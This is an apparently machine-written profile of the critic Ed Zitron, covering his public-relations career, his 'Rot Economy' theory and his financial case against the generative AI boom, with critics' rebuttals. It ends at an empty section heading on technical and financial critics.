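# Ed Zitron: from technology publicist to critic of the AI boom

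## How did Ed Zitron go from public relations to technology criticism?

Ed Zitron is an English writer, podcaster and publicist who in the mid-2020s became one of the most widely quoted critics of generative AI, the software that produces text, images, code or video on request. He argues in his newsletter, *Where's Your Ed At*, and on his podcast, *Better Offline*, that the generative AI industry is a bubble. He believes investors have put in far more money than the business can earn back, and that prices will eventually fall sharply. For most of his working life, though, he made his living getting technology companies into the news.

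### From games magazines to EZPR

Zitron, a Londoner born in 1986 or 1987, started out in 2004 on a video games magazine at Dennis Publishing. In *A Conversation With the World's Most Self-Loathing PR Person*, he told Newsweek's Schonfeld (2014) that he got ahead by doing work nobody else wanted, writing screenshot captions and short game guides, and later much longer guides. He then moved to *PC Zone*, a computer games magazine, where he stayed until about 2008.

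Then he moved into public relations, and by 2009 he was living in New York and hating his job. He had read four or five books about the trade and expected the work to involve parties. On his first day he found a large spreadsheet and a list of clients he had never heard of, and a manager told him to start pitching them. He was in the country on a visa and told Schonfeld that he felt he was fighting for his life every day. Things improved once he realized that talking to reporters counted as work and meant he didn't have to talk to other publicists.

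Zitron set up his own firm, EZPR, in 2012 or 2013. The year usually given is 2013, but he mentioned both in 2025 on Remarkable People, a podcast by the former Apple marketer Guy Kawasaki. The firm had three employees at the end of 2014, and he told Kawasaki that he had kept it at about that size on purpose and that when people asked when he would scale up, he asked them why he should.

A firm like this sells media relations. A company pays it a fee, and the publicist tries to get a reporter to write about the company or a producer to put its founder on air. Companies pay because readers trust an independent article more than an advertisement. According to Zitron, doing this work properly is mostly reading. The publicist follows what a reporter covers, waits for a client's story that fits, and sends a short message written for that reporter, who will often say no. A careless publicist uses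 a mail merge to send a hundred people the same email.

Zitron made a second career out of attacking bad public relations. In 2014 he registered for CES, the consumer electronics show in Las Vegas, as a columnist who wrote only about public relations. More than 200 publicists still pitched him, and he answered every one with a schoolyard joke. He had already written *This Is How You Pitch*, a beginner's guide that he hoped might put some readers off the profession. In 2018 he published *Fire Your Publicist*, for people who would rather do their own publicity.

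Zitron never really dropped the complaint he made in those years. He told Schonfeld that the large agencies were "scamming their clients" by billing for activity, and that any coverage they got was not the result of their skill. He later accused technology companies and their investors of much the same thing. In a Financial Times profile that Talking Biz News excerpted, Tabby Kinder heard "an apostate's disaffection" in his prose. That is only partly right, because an apostate is a former believer, and Zitron was calling his own industry a "fetid shit-pile" while he ran a firm in it.

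### The newsletter before AI

Zitron began the newsletter in 2020 with 300 subscribers and no plan. In *Thank You*, a December 2024 note to readers, he recalled it as a way "to process the complex feelings I have" about the technology industry. Remote work was an early theme. In a 2021 article for The Atlantic, he argued that managers wanted people back in the office because working from home threatened to show how little the managers did. He also wrote about layoffs, cryptocurrency and the metaverse, the shared virtual world on which Mark Zuckerberg had staked Facebook's parent company, Meta.

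Zitron had spent years as a publicist fitting clients' products to whatever reporters were covering that month, so he knew how easily companies could do the same with the metaverse. In spring 2023, he told the advertising trade publication AdExchanger, in *PR Provocateur Ed Zitron*, that the metaverse was a hype cycle Meta had manufactured to distract from the state of Facebook's brand. Other companies then joined in. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had praised the metaverse as a breakthrough in 2021, when by Zitron's reckoning Microsoft's metaverse products amounted to Teams, its video-meeting software.

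Elon Musk was another regular subject. By December 2023, when Zitron published *Elon's Gordian Knot*, he was working through other people's finances. He wrote that Musk was paying more than a billion dollars a year in interest on the debt from buying Twitter, which was on course for about $3 billion in revenue, while crudely telling its advertisers to go away. The article also included an early estimate of the running costs of an AI chatbot, Musk's Grok, which Zitron had to correct because he had mistaken 0.36 cents a query for 36 cents. He concluded that Musk's empire would begin to collapse in 2024, but Musk ended that year far richer than he started it.

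Zitron wrote in the same 2024 note that he had never been a financial or investigative journalist and had never published any financial analysis before that year. He had held back from writing about the biggest companies because he assumed he was missing something.

### The Rot Economy

*The Rot Economy*, an essay Zitron published in early 2023, tied these subjects together. It argues that investors judge a company by its growth, which Zitron defines as "more": more revenue, a higher valuation, or a bigger market share, whether or not the company is any better for it. Managers pursue that growth because they answer for the share price. A company can grow for a while by making something people want, but past a certain point it can keep growing only by making the product worse for users, for example with more advertising or search results that serve the seller. Investors don't object, because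 revenue still rises.

His main example is Google Search. People had started adding the word "Reddit" to their searches to avoid pages that publishers had written to rank well on Google. Google had no reason to fix this while its revenue kept rising. When it then announced a chatbot, Bard, Zitron thought the company had broken its own product and was now promoting the fix as innovation.

Venture capitalists are involved earlier, when they give young companies money in exchange for a stake. They profit when they sell the stake, so in his account they look for companies that resemble something a buyer will want. He points to Adam Neumann, who raised money for a new property venture he could not fully describe, even after his office-rental company WeWork had fallen from a valuation of $47 billion to $2.9 billion. Employees suffer as a result, because companies hastily hire people to look as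 if they are growing and dismiss them to look efficient, while the executives who got it wrong keep their jobs.

Zitron's description of Google Search will match many people's experience, but his stock market examples support his argument less well. He emphasizes that Meta's shares rose by double digits after Zuckerberg dismissed 11,000 people and promised a "year of efficiency", although Facebook's user growth had declined and the metaverse division had lost $13.7 billion. But the shares had earlier fallen because of metaverse spending, which Zitron also thought was a waste. Investors who cared about growth above all else should have been more patient with the expansion and less pleased by the cuts. These investors seem to have wanted profits. Uber is a harder case for him. He wrote in 2023 that it should not exist and might never make money, but it reported its first annual operating profit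 for that year, which gave shareholders some justification for tolerating the earlier losses.

The essay also doesn't fully explain why users stay when a product gets worse. The writer Cory Doctorow has a fuller answer in his theory of "enshittification", a word he coined in 2022 and later made the title of a book. He argues that an online platform is first good to its users, then exploits them for the benefit of business customers such as advertisers, and finally exploits the business customers as well. It gets away with this because by then neither group can easily go elsewhere. Doctorow explains how a platform can treat people badly without losing them, and Zitron explains why its managers would want to, so the two theories are more complementary than competing. Their remedies differ, however. Doctorow wants competition and a right to leave, whereas in the essay Zitron calls for a change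 in how major investors treat the companies they own.

Zitron's version applies more widely, since it needs only an owner who wants growth. A year later, he applied it to journalism in *Software Has Eaten The Media*. One example was The Messenger, a news site that raised $50 million, hired 300 people, chased traffic and shut down in February 2024 without paying severance. He now wrote, more clearly than anywhere in the original, that the rot came from decisions made to satisfy a party with no real interest in the product, which might be an investor, an executive or an algorithm. By the end of 2024, in *Never Forgive Them*, he was naming monopoly alongside growth as a cause, which partly closes the gap.

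In 2025 Zitron extended his theory about bad search results, telling Kawasaki that technology companies had not found a new market of the size they needed since the smartphone. They had tried virtual reality, smart homes and the metaverse, he said, and had grown desperate, so they turned next to generative AI. The theory thus became the foundation of his case against AI.

### A publicist who attacks technology companies

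Throughout these years, technology companies paid Zitron to get them coverage. In 2014 he told Schonfeld that his clients made gadgets, apps and security products, and that one repaired phones and another parked cars. The notes to PR After Hours' podcast episode *Ed Zitron on What PR Pros Get Wrong About Media Relations* (2021) give a fuller list, which includes the drone maker Skydio, the news app SmartNews, the home camera seller Wyze, the video game PUBG, the cryptocurrency payments company Flexa and the venture capital firm Storm Ventures. They also list blockchain and crypto among EZPR's fields. Four years later he told Kawasaki that he did not work with crypto companies, so his policy on clients has apparently changed.

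Zitron's AI clients draw the most questions. *The Many Sides of Ed Zitron*, a WIRED profile (Craggs, 2026), reported that he was doing publicity for AI companies while denouncing the AI industry. In a passage reprinted by Longreads (2025), Craggs called this an obvious contradiction, one that Zitron "doesn't hide but which he rarely discusses", and asked, "Can a flack [publicist] be a prophet on the side?" The strongest objection is that he has told readers AI is not a real industry while taking money to promote parts of it. Readers also can't easily check whether he goes easy on clients or hard on their competitors.

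When Kawasaki asked him about this directly, Zitron said he keeps the two jobs apart "quite aggressively" and gives clients no coverage in his newsletter or podcast. When he ran a live radio show at CES, he invited journalists on before pitching them anything, so that no invitation could look like a trade. He said he takes on only clients he respects and would turn down Meta, Google and Microsoft. He would probably accept Apple, though he called its App Store evil and said he would keep saying so if Apple hired him.

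This deals with the cruder kind of conflict, in which a client buys praise, but does less about the benefit that Zitron's writing brings to his PR business. He told Kawasaki that clients seem to like his writing because journalists who know his work are more willing to deal with him. The criticism therefore helps to sell the publicity even if no client ever appears in it. The separation is also incomplete in small ways. The newsletter's page *About Where's Your Ed At* directs reporters and would-be advertisers to an EZPR email address.

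Still, he has hardly hidden the job. Scientific American named him as EZPR's chief executive in the author note to his article about OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. If Zitron were protecting AI clients, he would also have good reason to be gentler about AI. When Craggs asked whether the ranting had lost him business, he said no. One client had thought he was a little mean to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, given how hard it is to found a company. Zitron replied that this wasn't about the client, and that Altman was a terrible businessman who was burning billions of dollars.

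That exchange probably explains why he sees less of a contradiction than other people do. He told Craggs that someone with a small firm has to take in more than he spends or lose it, and he finds it offensive to watch people celebrate founders who lose five or ten billion dollars in a year. In a passage of the profile that Roush (2025) excerpted in *The growing Ed Zitron media empire*, Craggs compared him to a small business owner glaring at the waste of big industry, and wondered whether the same chief executives would offend him less if they were making billions. *The Rot Economy* suggests they would still offend him, since Google and Meta were both very profitable when he wrote it.

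The question has since become somewhat less important because the balance of his work has changed. In December 2024 he still ran the PR firm by day and called the newsletter a kind of side project. In August 2026 he wrote in *The AI Hater's Manifesto* (Zitron, 2026) that the newsletter had begun "on the side of another job I no longer really do" and that its paid edition and the podcast "are now my business". He did not name the other job, but given the earlier note, he almost certainly meant EZPR.

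The firm seems to have stayed open but changed its description. An older biography in Multitude's *Ed Zitron is Pissed Off About Big Tech* lists him as chief executive of the "Media Relations and Public Relations company EZPR". His own site now has "Media Relations and Primary Research", and in June 2026 IT Brew's *Ed Zitron on AI bubbles, government subsidies, and more* introduced him as head of "EZ Primary Research". These are most likely all one company, with "PR" now standing for "Primary Research" instead of "Public Relations". "No longer really" is consistent with his still having a client or two. But by his own account he now earns most of his living from readers and listeners, and selling a $70-a-year subscription to a newsletter about the AI bubble gives him a different kind of commercial interest.

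## What is his case against generative AI, and how has it changed?

Zitron argues that generative AI models do too little reliably, that serving them costs more than customers pay, that the revenue will never repay what companies are spending on data centres, and that the press repeats what the companies say without checking it. He has made all four claims since 2024. At first he mostly argued that the technology didn't work well enough, but by 2026 he was mostly arguing about prices, debt and whether the revenue figures were real. His main target throughout has been the large language model (LLM), the kind of generative AI that is trained on large amounts of text and underlies ChatGPT.

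### From capability to cost

In late 2023 he was more interested in who controlled OpenAI. Its nonprofit board had dismissed Sam Altman, then taken him back within days after hundreds of employees threatened to leave and Microsoft stepped in. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, Zitron took this as proof that a nonprofit could not restrain a company its investors wanted to grow. He mentioned money only in passing, noting that OpenAI was on course for more than $1 billion in revenue that year but still wasn't clearly profitable, which he put down to the cost of cloud computing.

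By March 2024, when he published *Have We Reached Peak AI?*, Zitron was criticizing the product itself. In one interview he watched, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, could not say whether the company had trained its video generator on YouTube videos. In others, he found executives describing what AI would "eventually" do while reporters rarely asked how. He then looked for businesses making money from it. Salesforce expected no material contribution from its AI products that year. The accounting firm KPMG had bought 47,000 subscriptions to Microsoft's Copilot assistant at a discount, without working out how much its staff would benefit. The one exception he found was the payments company Klarna, which forecast a $40 million gain from its support bot.

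His explanation was hallucination, the tendency of these models to produce false statements that sound confident. An LLM generates a likely answer from its training data and has no separate way to check whether it is true, so he argued that developers could never fix the problem. He also thought progress had "unquestionably slowed", and he gave the industry three quarters to prove itself.

Zitron proposed a motive for the AI boom in *The Rot-Com Bubble* (June 2024), which tied generative AI to the Rot Economy and dated the industry's shortage of new ideas to about 2019. In *How Does OpenAI Survive?* (July 2024), he cited estimates from the technology news site The Information that OpenAI was spending about $4 billion a year on Microsoft's servers, up to $3 billion on training and perhaps $1.5 billion on staff, against revenue of $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion. To last more than two years, he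 argued, it would have to keep raising more money than any start-up in history, cut its costs enormously and find uses for its models that nobody had yet thought of. He did not say that OpenAI would certainly collapse, and he granted that people found the models useful for digging through large data sets, summarizing articles and making images. But he thought a product this expensive needed to be essential, and that generative AI wasn't.

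A year later he turned to the companies paying for the data centres. *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble* (July 2025) calculated that Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Tesla would spend more than $560 billion over two years on AI capital expenditure (long-lasting assets such as data centres and their chips) and get about $35 billion in AI revenue in return. Even that revenue figure made their AI business look better than it was, because $10 billion of Microsoft's $13 billion came from OpenAI, which was renting servers at roughly what they cost to run. Much of the spending went to the chipmaker Nvidia, which got 42% of its revenue from those five companies. Zitron concluded that a large part of the US stock market depended on a handful of customers buying more chips every quarter.

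His comparison counts the companies' whole capital budgets, although Amazon's also pays for warehouses, and it sets the cost of assets that last for years against the revenue from their first year or two. The sixteen-to-one ratio therefore shows only that the investment had not paid off by 2025. Whether it ever will depends on how fast revenue grows.

In *AI Is Slowing Down* (June 2026), Zitron estimated that the industry would need $3 trillion or more in revenue by the end of 2030. Developers had plans for 190 gigawatts of data centres, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had put the cost at $80 billion to $100 billion a gigawatt. Zitron calculated a total of $9.5 trillion to $15 trillion, though his own inputs give $15.2 trillion to $19 trillion. He estimated that lenders were issuing barely $250 billion a year in data centre debt. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, alone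 had promised to buy about $375 billion of computing power and chips, and he wrote that it would need revenue of $174 billion a year by 2029 to pay for them.

### Which claims depend on which

Zitron's claim about capital expenditure depends the least on his other claims. In a May 2026 issue of Where's Your Ed At, he accepted for the sake of argument that Anthropic had $45 billion in annualised revenue, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, and no operating costs. He wrote that the money still would not repay a single year of the big technology companies' capital expenditure from 2023 or 2024. That could be true even if the models work well and every customer is profitable, because the business could still be too small to repay what its backers have spent on it.

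If serving customers also loses money, the position is much worse, because growth adds to the losses. But young companies often sell below cost for a while, which ruins them only if customers refuse to pay more later. Customers who get valuable work out of an LLM will probably accept a price rise, so his claim about serving costs depends on his claim about reliability.

His standard for reliability is strict. In *I Will Never Respect A Website* (spring 2026), he wrote that "any chance of any mistakes of any kind are unforgivable", and pointed out that the first iPhone took a photo every time its owner pressed the button. He also argued that most "agents", which companies sell as AI that carries out tasks by itself, are chatbots connected to other software, and that the user still does most of the work. One of his examples is the reporter Alex Heath, who dictates his ideas to Claude, spends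 up to half an hour revising the draft with it, and says he spends 30% to 40% less time writing. Zitron doubts that Heath saves any time, but he offers no measurement. A tool that makes mistakes is still worth having if checking its work takes less time than doing the work yourself.

The complaint about the press supports none of the other three, since OpenAI could be making money even if reporters were as gullible as he thinks. It mostly explains why other people don't see what he sees, although in *Bursting Bubbles* (November 2026) he gives it a larger role. He argues there that OpenAI and Anthropic could never have raised the money to build their current models without flattering early coverage. He also complains, more specifically, that the big cloud companies credit AI with their growth without saying how much revenue it brings in, and that most people let them.

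### What a $200 subscription costs

AI companies measure use in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of a word. Software developers who connect a program to a model pay a list price for each token, while subscribers pay a flat monthly fee for use up to a limit. In 2026 Zitron reported finding users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, who used $1,000 to $2,000 worth of tokens in a week on a $200-a-month plan. "This isn't a real business," he wrote, in a passage quoted in *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*, a critique that the online magazine The Argument published that spring.

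Over a month, that is about $4,300 to $8,700 of tokens at list prices, or 22 to 43 times the fee. Inference (running a trained model to answer requests) should cost OpenAI less than it charges for the tokens, unless it sells them at a loss too, but outsiders don't know how much less. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, assumed a gross margin of 75%, so a dollar's worth of tokens would cost 25 cents to produce. Zitron thinks this assumption is absurdly generous. The newsletter AI Fire suggested about 10 cents, on the weak ground that two large Chinese models sell for roughly a tenth of Anthropic's prices.

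The table below is based on a user in the middle of Zitron's range, who uses $6,500 of tokens a month, and a hypothetical ordinary subscriber, who pays the same $200 but costs $50 to serve.

| Cost of producing $1 of tokens | Monthly cost of the heavy user | Loss after the $200 fee | Ordinary subscribers needed to cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $6,500 | $6,300 | 42 |
| $0.25 | $1,625 | $1,425 | 10 |
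| $0.10 | $650 | $450 | 3 |

OpenAI loses money on the heavy user in every row, so Zitron is right about that customer. Whether it loses money on the whole plan depends on how common such customers are. They would have to make up more than about 2% of subscribers in the top row, or 25% in the bottom row. Cases posted online can't show how common they are, because people with startling bills are more likely to post about them. In an earlier article about Anthropic's coding tool, *Anthropic Is Bleeding Out*, Zitron acknowledged that his figures assumed the cases were representative, but he found it hard to imagine that they were outliers.

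The Argument compared the plans to an all-you-can-eat restaurant, which makes money on the typical lunch guest and loses it on the hungriest. Zitron answered a similar point about gym memberships in *AI's Brokenomics* (June 2026). He wrote that if 2,000 people pay $20 a month and cost almost nothing to serve, three people using $14,000 of tokens each will use up all the revenue. His calculation again treats the list price of tokens as their cost. It also mixes up two plans, because SemiAnalysis got $14,000 of tokens from a $200 subscription. If all 2,000 people paid $200, using up the revenue would take 29 such users at list price, or about 115 at SemiAnalysis's margin.

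However, he could use the same test to make a better reply. SemiAnalysis found that a $200 plan allowed up to $8,000 of tokens from Anthropic or $14,000 from OpenAI. At a 75% margin, $200 covers the cost of only $800 of tokens, so even a subscriber who isn't an extreme user can become unprofitable, since it takes only a tenth of the Anthropic allowance or 6% of OpenAI's.

Whether the subscriptions are profitable therefore depends on how much the average subscriber uses. In *AI's Economics Don't Make Sense* (spring 2026), Zitron himself quotes Anthropic's documentation, which said that developers at companies using its coding tool, Claude Code, averaged $150 to $250 of tokens a month. At SemiAnalysis's margin, each developer would cost about $50 a month to serve, the figure in the table, and a $200 plan would be very profitable if its subscribers used that much. Subscribers probably use more,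 since companies that pay by the token have a reason to economize and people who buy a $200 plan expect to use it heavily.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, took a broader approach, The Argument reports, comparing OpenAI's costs and revenue over the whole life of one model, GPT-5. OpenAI made money serving GPT-5, but not enough to recover the cost of developing it before the next model replaced it. This counts against Zitron's claim that every AI service loses money on its customers, but supports his broader case that the business is unprofitable.

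When people tell Zitron that AI companies could simply stop training new models, he replies that their existing models would eventually fall into obscurity, so training is a permanent expense. Epoch's finding fits this well. But he also says that if inference were profitable, the companies would have stopped training already. That doesn't follow, because even a company with profitable inference would have to keep training to stop its models from falling into obscurity.

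### Token-based billing

In *The Subprime AI Crisis* (2024), Zitron predicted that AI companies would eventually have to raise their subsidized prices and that customers would balk. He thinks this happened in 2026. By his account, Anthropic and OpenAI moved their business customers early that year to token-based billing, which charges for the amount of text a model processes instead of a flat fee. Zitron then reported, from leaked documents, that Microsoft would do the same for its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot. Microsoft announced the change a week later, effective June 1. A $19 plan would now buy $19 of tokens. DSHR's Blog (2026), which shares his view of the industry, argued that the companies would have liked to keep prices low until they had gone public, but were losing money too fast to wait.

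His argument is mainly about how pricing affects customers' habits. A flat fee hides the cost of each request, so people use the models freely and tolerate their failures. Under token-based billing, customers pay for every failed attempt. Managers then ask what the company got for its money and cut back when nobody can say. This reduces revenue at AI companies that have already promised to buy enormous amounts of computing power.

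The first part of this clearly happened. Uber used up its annual AI budget within months, and its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said he could not yet link the spending to more useful features. J.R. Storment, who runs the FinOps Foundation, which focuses on managing technology costs, told TechCrunch that in April he began hearing from companies already three times over their token budgets for the year. *Today's AI is Economically Unsustainable for Education* reprints his remarks. By September, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had cut the price of one model by 80%, Anthropic had announced its own cuts, and customers were moving to cheaper models.

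It is less clear that businesses are giving up on AI. They overran their budgets because their employees used it so much. Rogelberg (2026), in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*, reported an economist's warning that lower prices were pushing total spending up. This is usually called the Jevons paradox. When greater efficiency makes a technology cheaper to use, people may use so much more of it that total consumption rises.

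Zitron rejects the comparison. He says the AI companies were cutting prices because customers complained, not because their products had become more efficient. This is a sound point about profit, since selling more at a lower price increases losses if costs haven't fallen. But it has little bearing on demand, because customers have no reason to care why a price fell.

The price cuts also make it hard to accept Zitron's claim that the list price is the true price. OpenAI now charges a fifth of what it used to for that model, so either the old price included a large mark-up or OpenAI is now selling the model at a loss. Zitron assumes the loss, but an outsider can't tell from the price alone.

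### The allegations about revenue

The Argument accuses Zitron of changing his case without admitting it. In 2024 and 2025, it says, he argued that companies weren't really using AI and that the technology would not get much better or cheaper. Companies then began using it, and the models improved. By the magazine's figures, about 30% of Fortune 500 companies now have a contract with a leading AI start-up, and GPT-4-level performance costs about a thousandth of what it did when OpenAI released GPT-4. So in 2026, according to the magazine, he turned to alleging fraud.

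OpenAI said in March 2026 that it was taking in $2 billion a month. Zitron compared the company to FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in a fraud, and wrote that he had no proof but would bet that OpenAI was counting free tokens as revenue. He also asked how Anthropic's monthly revenue could have risen from $700 million in December 2025 to as much as $2.5 billion in April. The only explanations he offered were false figures and an industry-wide craze for burning tokens. The Argument points out that he never considered whether customers might find the product useful. In the passages it quotes, he expresses suspicion and disbelief but cites no documents.

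The magazine is right about the change of emphasis, but it overstates how much of his case depends on fraud. He was already writing mainly about costs and funding in July 2024, long before the argument about adoption had failed. In the May 2026 issue he took Anthropic's revenue as given and still found it too small, so that part of his case would hold even if every published figure were accurate. But the allegations do make his case harder to argue, because having decided that the figures are false, he can't make much use of the ones that support him, such as Epoch's finding about GPT-5.

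The magazine also says he counts contradictory facts against the industry. He argues that companies are building more data centres than demand can justify, and also that many of the promised data centres are late or cancelled, although building fewer should reduce the companies' losses.

Zitron's own work suggests a partial answer: different companies get hurt. According to *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble*, Nvidia has to sell more chips each quarter than the last, so a cancelled data centre harms Nvidia and its shareholders even if it saves the buyer from a bad investment. But nobody has to repay the cost of a data centre that was never built, so Zitron can't count the cost of all 190 gigawatts against the industry and also say that much of that capacity won't exist.

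### What he concedes

Zitron now credits LLMs with more ability than he used to. In March 2024 he said AI could do "not that much, and not much more in the future". By July 2025 he wrote that there were coding and search products "that people like and pay for". In *The AI Hater's Manifesto* (August 2026), he called LLMs interesting and said they could speed up small tasks that a person can manage and check. He described using one to fix his son's Minecraft add-on in half an hour. He used another to install a mod, which worked until he asked for help with the controller and the model broke other things. He would not trust an LLM with anything critical, and his main objection was now that the results could not justify the cost.

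In *Bursting Bubbles* he went further and agreed that LLMs are "a dangerous new tool" for the average cybercriminal, but he says this does nothing to disprove his thesis that the industry has overstated what AI can do. The concession seems bigger than he allows, because breaking into computer systems is skilled work, and companies already pay people well to find the same weaknesses before criminals do.

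His case therefore rests mostly on cost, where his critics are also less certain. The Argument says AI is plainly worth paying for, and its writer pays $100 a month for Claude. But the magazine also says that coding alone is probably too small a market to justify all the planned data centres, at least for anyone who expects AI to stop improving.

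## How did he build his audience, and where does he stand among AI sceptics?

Zitron's newsletter grew from 22,000 subscribers at the end of 2023 to more than 100,000 in 2026, so roughly four in five joined while he was arguing that the generative AI industry was a bubble. In a Guardian interview, *Ed Zitron on big tech, backlash, boom and bust*, Rose (2026) called him "something of a cult figure" but no longer quite an outsider.

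### Readers and listeners

| Date | Newsletter subscribers | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 300 | Remarkable People |
| December 2023 | 22,000 | Zitron, a year later |
| December 2024 | 49,250 | Zitron |
| 2025 | more than 60,000 | Remarkable People |
| January 2026 | more than 80,000 | Rose |
| Later in 2026 | 105,000 | Zitron, on an undated page |

Half of these figures come from Zitron, and the others probably do too, since outsiders can't see the mailing list. They include everyone who gets the free emails. He says that 55% to 60% of recipients open them, about the same share as in 2024, which suggests that newer subscribers read him as much as older ones do. The list gained roughly 30,000 people in 2024, which more than doubled it, and roughly 30,000 more over the next thirteen months, an increase of about 60%.

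Cool Zone Media, the company behind the podcast *Behind the Bastards*, recruited him because of his newsletter, and he signed the contract for his own podcast, *Better Offline*, around the end of 2023. By mid-March, The Nation's *Silicon Valley Deserves Your Anger w/ Ed Zitron* (2024) was introducing him as the host of *Better Offline*. He often publishes an essay and also reads a version of it on the show.

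He also knew from his years in public relations what reporters want. In his December 2024 note, he invited them onto the podcast, saying that their employers often kept them from making a name for themselves and that his listeners would remember them. This probably helps him too, because a reporter who has been on the show knows to call him for a quote about AI.

On his website, Zitron gives broadcasters a phone number and promises to arrive well prepared. In January 2025, news of a cheap Chinese model, DeepSeek, set off a sell-off that cut almost $600 billion from Nvidia's value in a day. The public radio programme *On the Media* had him on that week to explain it, in WNYC Studios' *Brooke Talks AI With Ed Zitron*. He told listeners that the AI companies had never had much behind them.

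### What he sells

Zitron gives many of his essays away and uses them to advertise a paid edition, which costs $7 a month, $18 a quarter or $70 a year. He promises paying readers 10,000 to 18,000 words a week, including long analyses of the finances of Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. He doesn't say how many people pay. If 1% of his 105,000 subscribers bought the annual plan, he would take in about $73,500 a year before costs. If 5% did, he would take in about $370,000.

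Zitron also sells sponsorships, but he won't tie their price to clicks and says he doesn't need the advertising. In *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble*, he denied writing anything for clicks and said he held no stocks or short positions (bets that a share price will fall).

In the second half of 2024 he sold a book, *Why Everything Stopped Working*, to Penguin Random House. He expected it to come out in 2026, but his website now lists it for mid-2027.

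### The attack on Prabhakar Raghavan

Zitron's methods are easiest to see in his essay *The Man Who Killed Google Search* (April 2024). He took emails that the US Justice Department had released in its antitrust case against Google and made them into a story. Its hero was Ben Gomes, who had worked on search since 1999 and was running it when the emails were written, and its villain was Prabhakar Raghavan, then the head of advertising.

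In February 2019, Google's advertising managers declared a "code yellow", an internal emergency, because search revenue was falling behind plan. They wanted people to search more often. Gomes complained that search was "getting too close to the money". In a draft email to Raghavan, he wrote that his team could easily increase searches by making the product worse, for example by turning off spelling correction, and that he was deeply uncomfortable with this. That May, Google made the ads in its mobile results look much more like ordinary links. In 2020, it gave Gomes's job to Raghavan.

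Zitron quotes the emails in detail and urges readers to look them up. He also calls Raghavan a "computer scientist class traitor" and "a management consultant wearing an engineer costume", then admits that, as far as he could tell, Raghavan had never worked as a management consultant. He adds that Yahoo's share of the search market fell from 30.4% to 13.4% during Raghavan's years there. The essay takes about 14 minutes to read, which is short by his later standards.

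The emails show that the advertising side pressed the search team for growth and that Gomes hated the pressure, but not that anyone damaged the search results to achieve that growth. Zitron inferred the damage from a change to Google's rankings in March 2019, after which sites that earlier updates had pushed down began to recover. He said he was guessing, but thought Google had undone its own improvements to raise revenue.

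Google called this "baseless speculation" and said its advertising systems did not affect unpaid results. Zitron's *In Response To Google* cited an analysis by the search data company Sistrix, which found that 75% of the sites that gained from the update had lost ground in 2018. This is good evidence that the update reversed some effects of the earlier ones, but it doesn't explain why. Roger Monti, a trade journalist whom Zitron also cited, thought an actual rollback was "highly unlikely".

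Other technology writers mostly accepted the story. Tsai's *The Man Who Killed Google Search* (2024), a round-up of reactions named after the essay, quotes the blogger John Gruber, who concluded that search had become "a subsidiary of ads". It also quotes an anonymous former Google search engineer, who had heard that the bigger loss was the departure of Amit Singhal. Singhal led search until 2016 and wanted to limit machine learning so that people could still understand and correct the rankings. After he left, teams added machine learning everywhere, and its faults were harder to find. If that is right, the trouble began well before Raghavan took over.

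The programmer Dan Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), also doubts that one executive explains the decline. Luu was at Google in 2013, when a search engineer predicted how ads would be made to look like search results. Each small step towards that made more money in tests, so the engineer expected Google to take many of them over several years, and colleagues who objected to struggle to argue against any single one. Luu says this happened, and would have happened whether or not Raghavan ran search.

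Luu means this as a criticism of Zitron, but it illustrates the Rot Economy better than the Raghavan essay does. If the pursuit of growth makes a product worse whoever is in charge, then Zitron's theory is right and Raghavan, whom he blames, matters much less. Zitron could reply that somebody still has to approve each change, and the emails show one executive resisting the pressure while others applied it. But he treats almost anything that happens to Raghavan as evidence for his view. Google later made Raghavan its chief technologist and gave search to someone else. In *A Requiem for Prabhakar Raghavan*, an episode of *Better Offline*, Zitron took the removal as a sign that Google might be falling apart.

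### Length and anger

Critics say that Zitron's long, angry essays take too much work to rebut. Luu spent more than 1,000 words on one small part of a talk Zitron gave in 2024, and estimates that answering its first 90 seconds properly would take 30 to 60 minutes, even with all the facts at hand. Juho Snellman, whom Luu quotes, calls the method a "gish gallop", a debating term for making more claims than an opponent has time to answer. Snellman tried correcting individual mistakes in online comments, and people complained that the corrections were too long. Luu says that when someone refutes a claim, Zitron's defenders point to another that nobody has refuted yet.

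In *Ed Zitron Is Not an A.I. Skeptic*, the blogger Nick Heer calls each article an "impenetrable wall of text" and finds it weird that Zitron advertises the word count. Heer suspects that extreme length often serves to separate committed readers from everyone else.

Luu also quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski's explanation for the anger. Zalewski argues that writers get more attention for a provocative opinion than for a balanced one, so they become more extreme, until the opinion is a personal brand they can't easily change. Zitron's account of 2024 fits this explanation well. In his December note, he wrote that whenever he worried he had gone too hard, the support from readers surprised him, and his editor, Matt Hughes, would reassure him and go through the logic of the argument. Zitron's favourite essay was *Never Forgive Them*, in which he thought he had gone hardest.

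He has also been writing more. He published about 800,000 words in the newsletter's first four years, and at the rate he now advertises, the paid edition would contain between 520,000 and 940,000 words a year.

Zitron replied to complaints like these in a Reddit comment that Luu reprints. He says people who call his anger an act are usually repressed, and that he refuses to hide what he feels. He thinks others dislike him because he did not come up through a big newspaper or a bank, and because his thoroughness "reflects badly" on their own work. Luu has watched videos of him and thinks the anger looks performed, but concedes that Zitron may just show anger in an unusual way.

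Whether Zitron is really angry matters little to his argument. His claim to be thorough matters more, and readers can check it by looking at how he handles evidence against him. He did fairly well in the Google dispute, where he labelled his guess as a guess and quoted Monti's doubts. He did worse on Anthropic's revenue, where he never considered ordinary demand. Some of the length of his writing is excusable because data centre finance is complicated, and Luu's review is also very long.

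### Technical and financial critics

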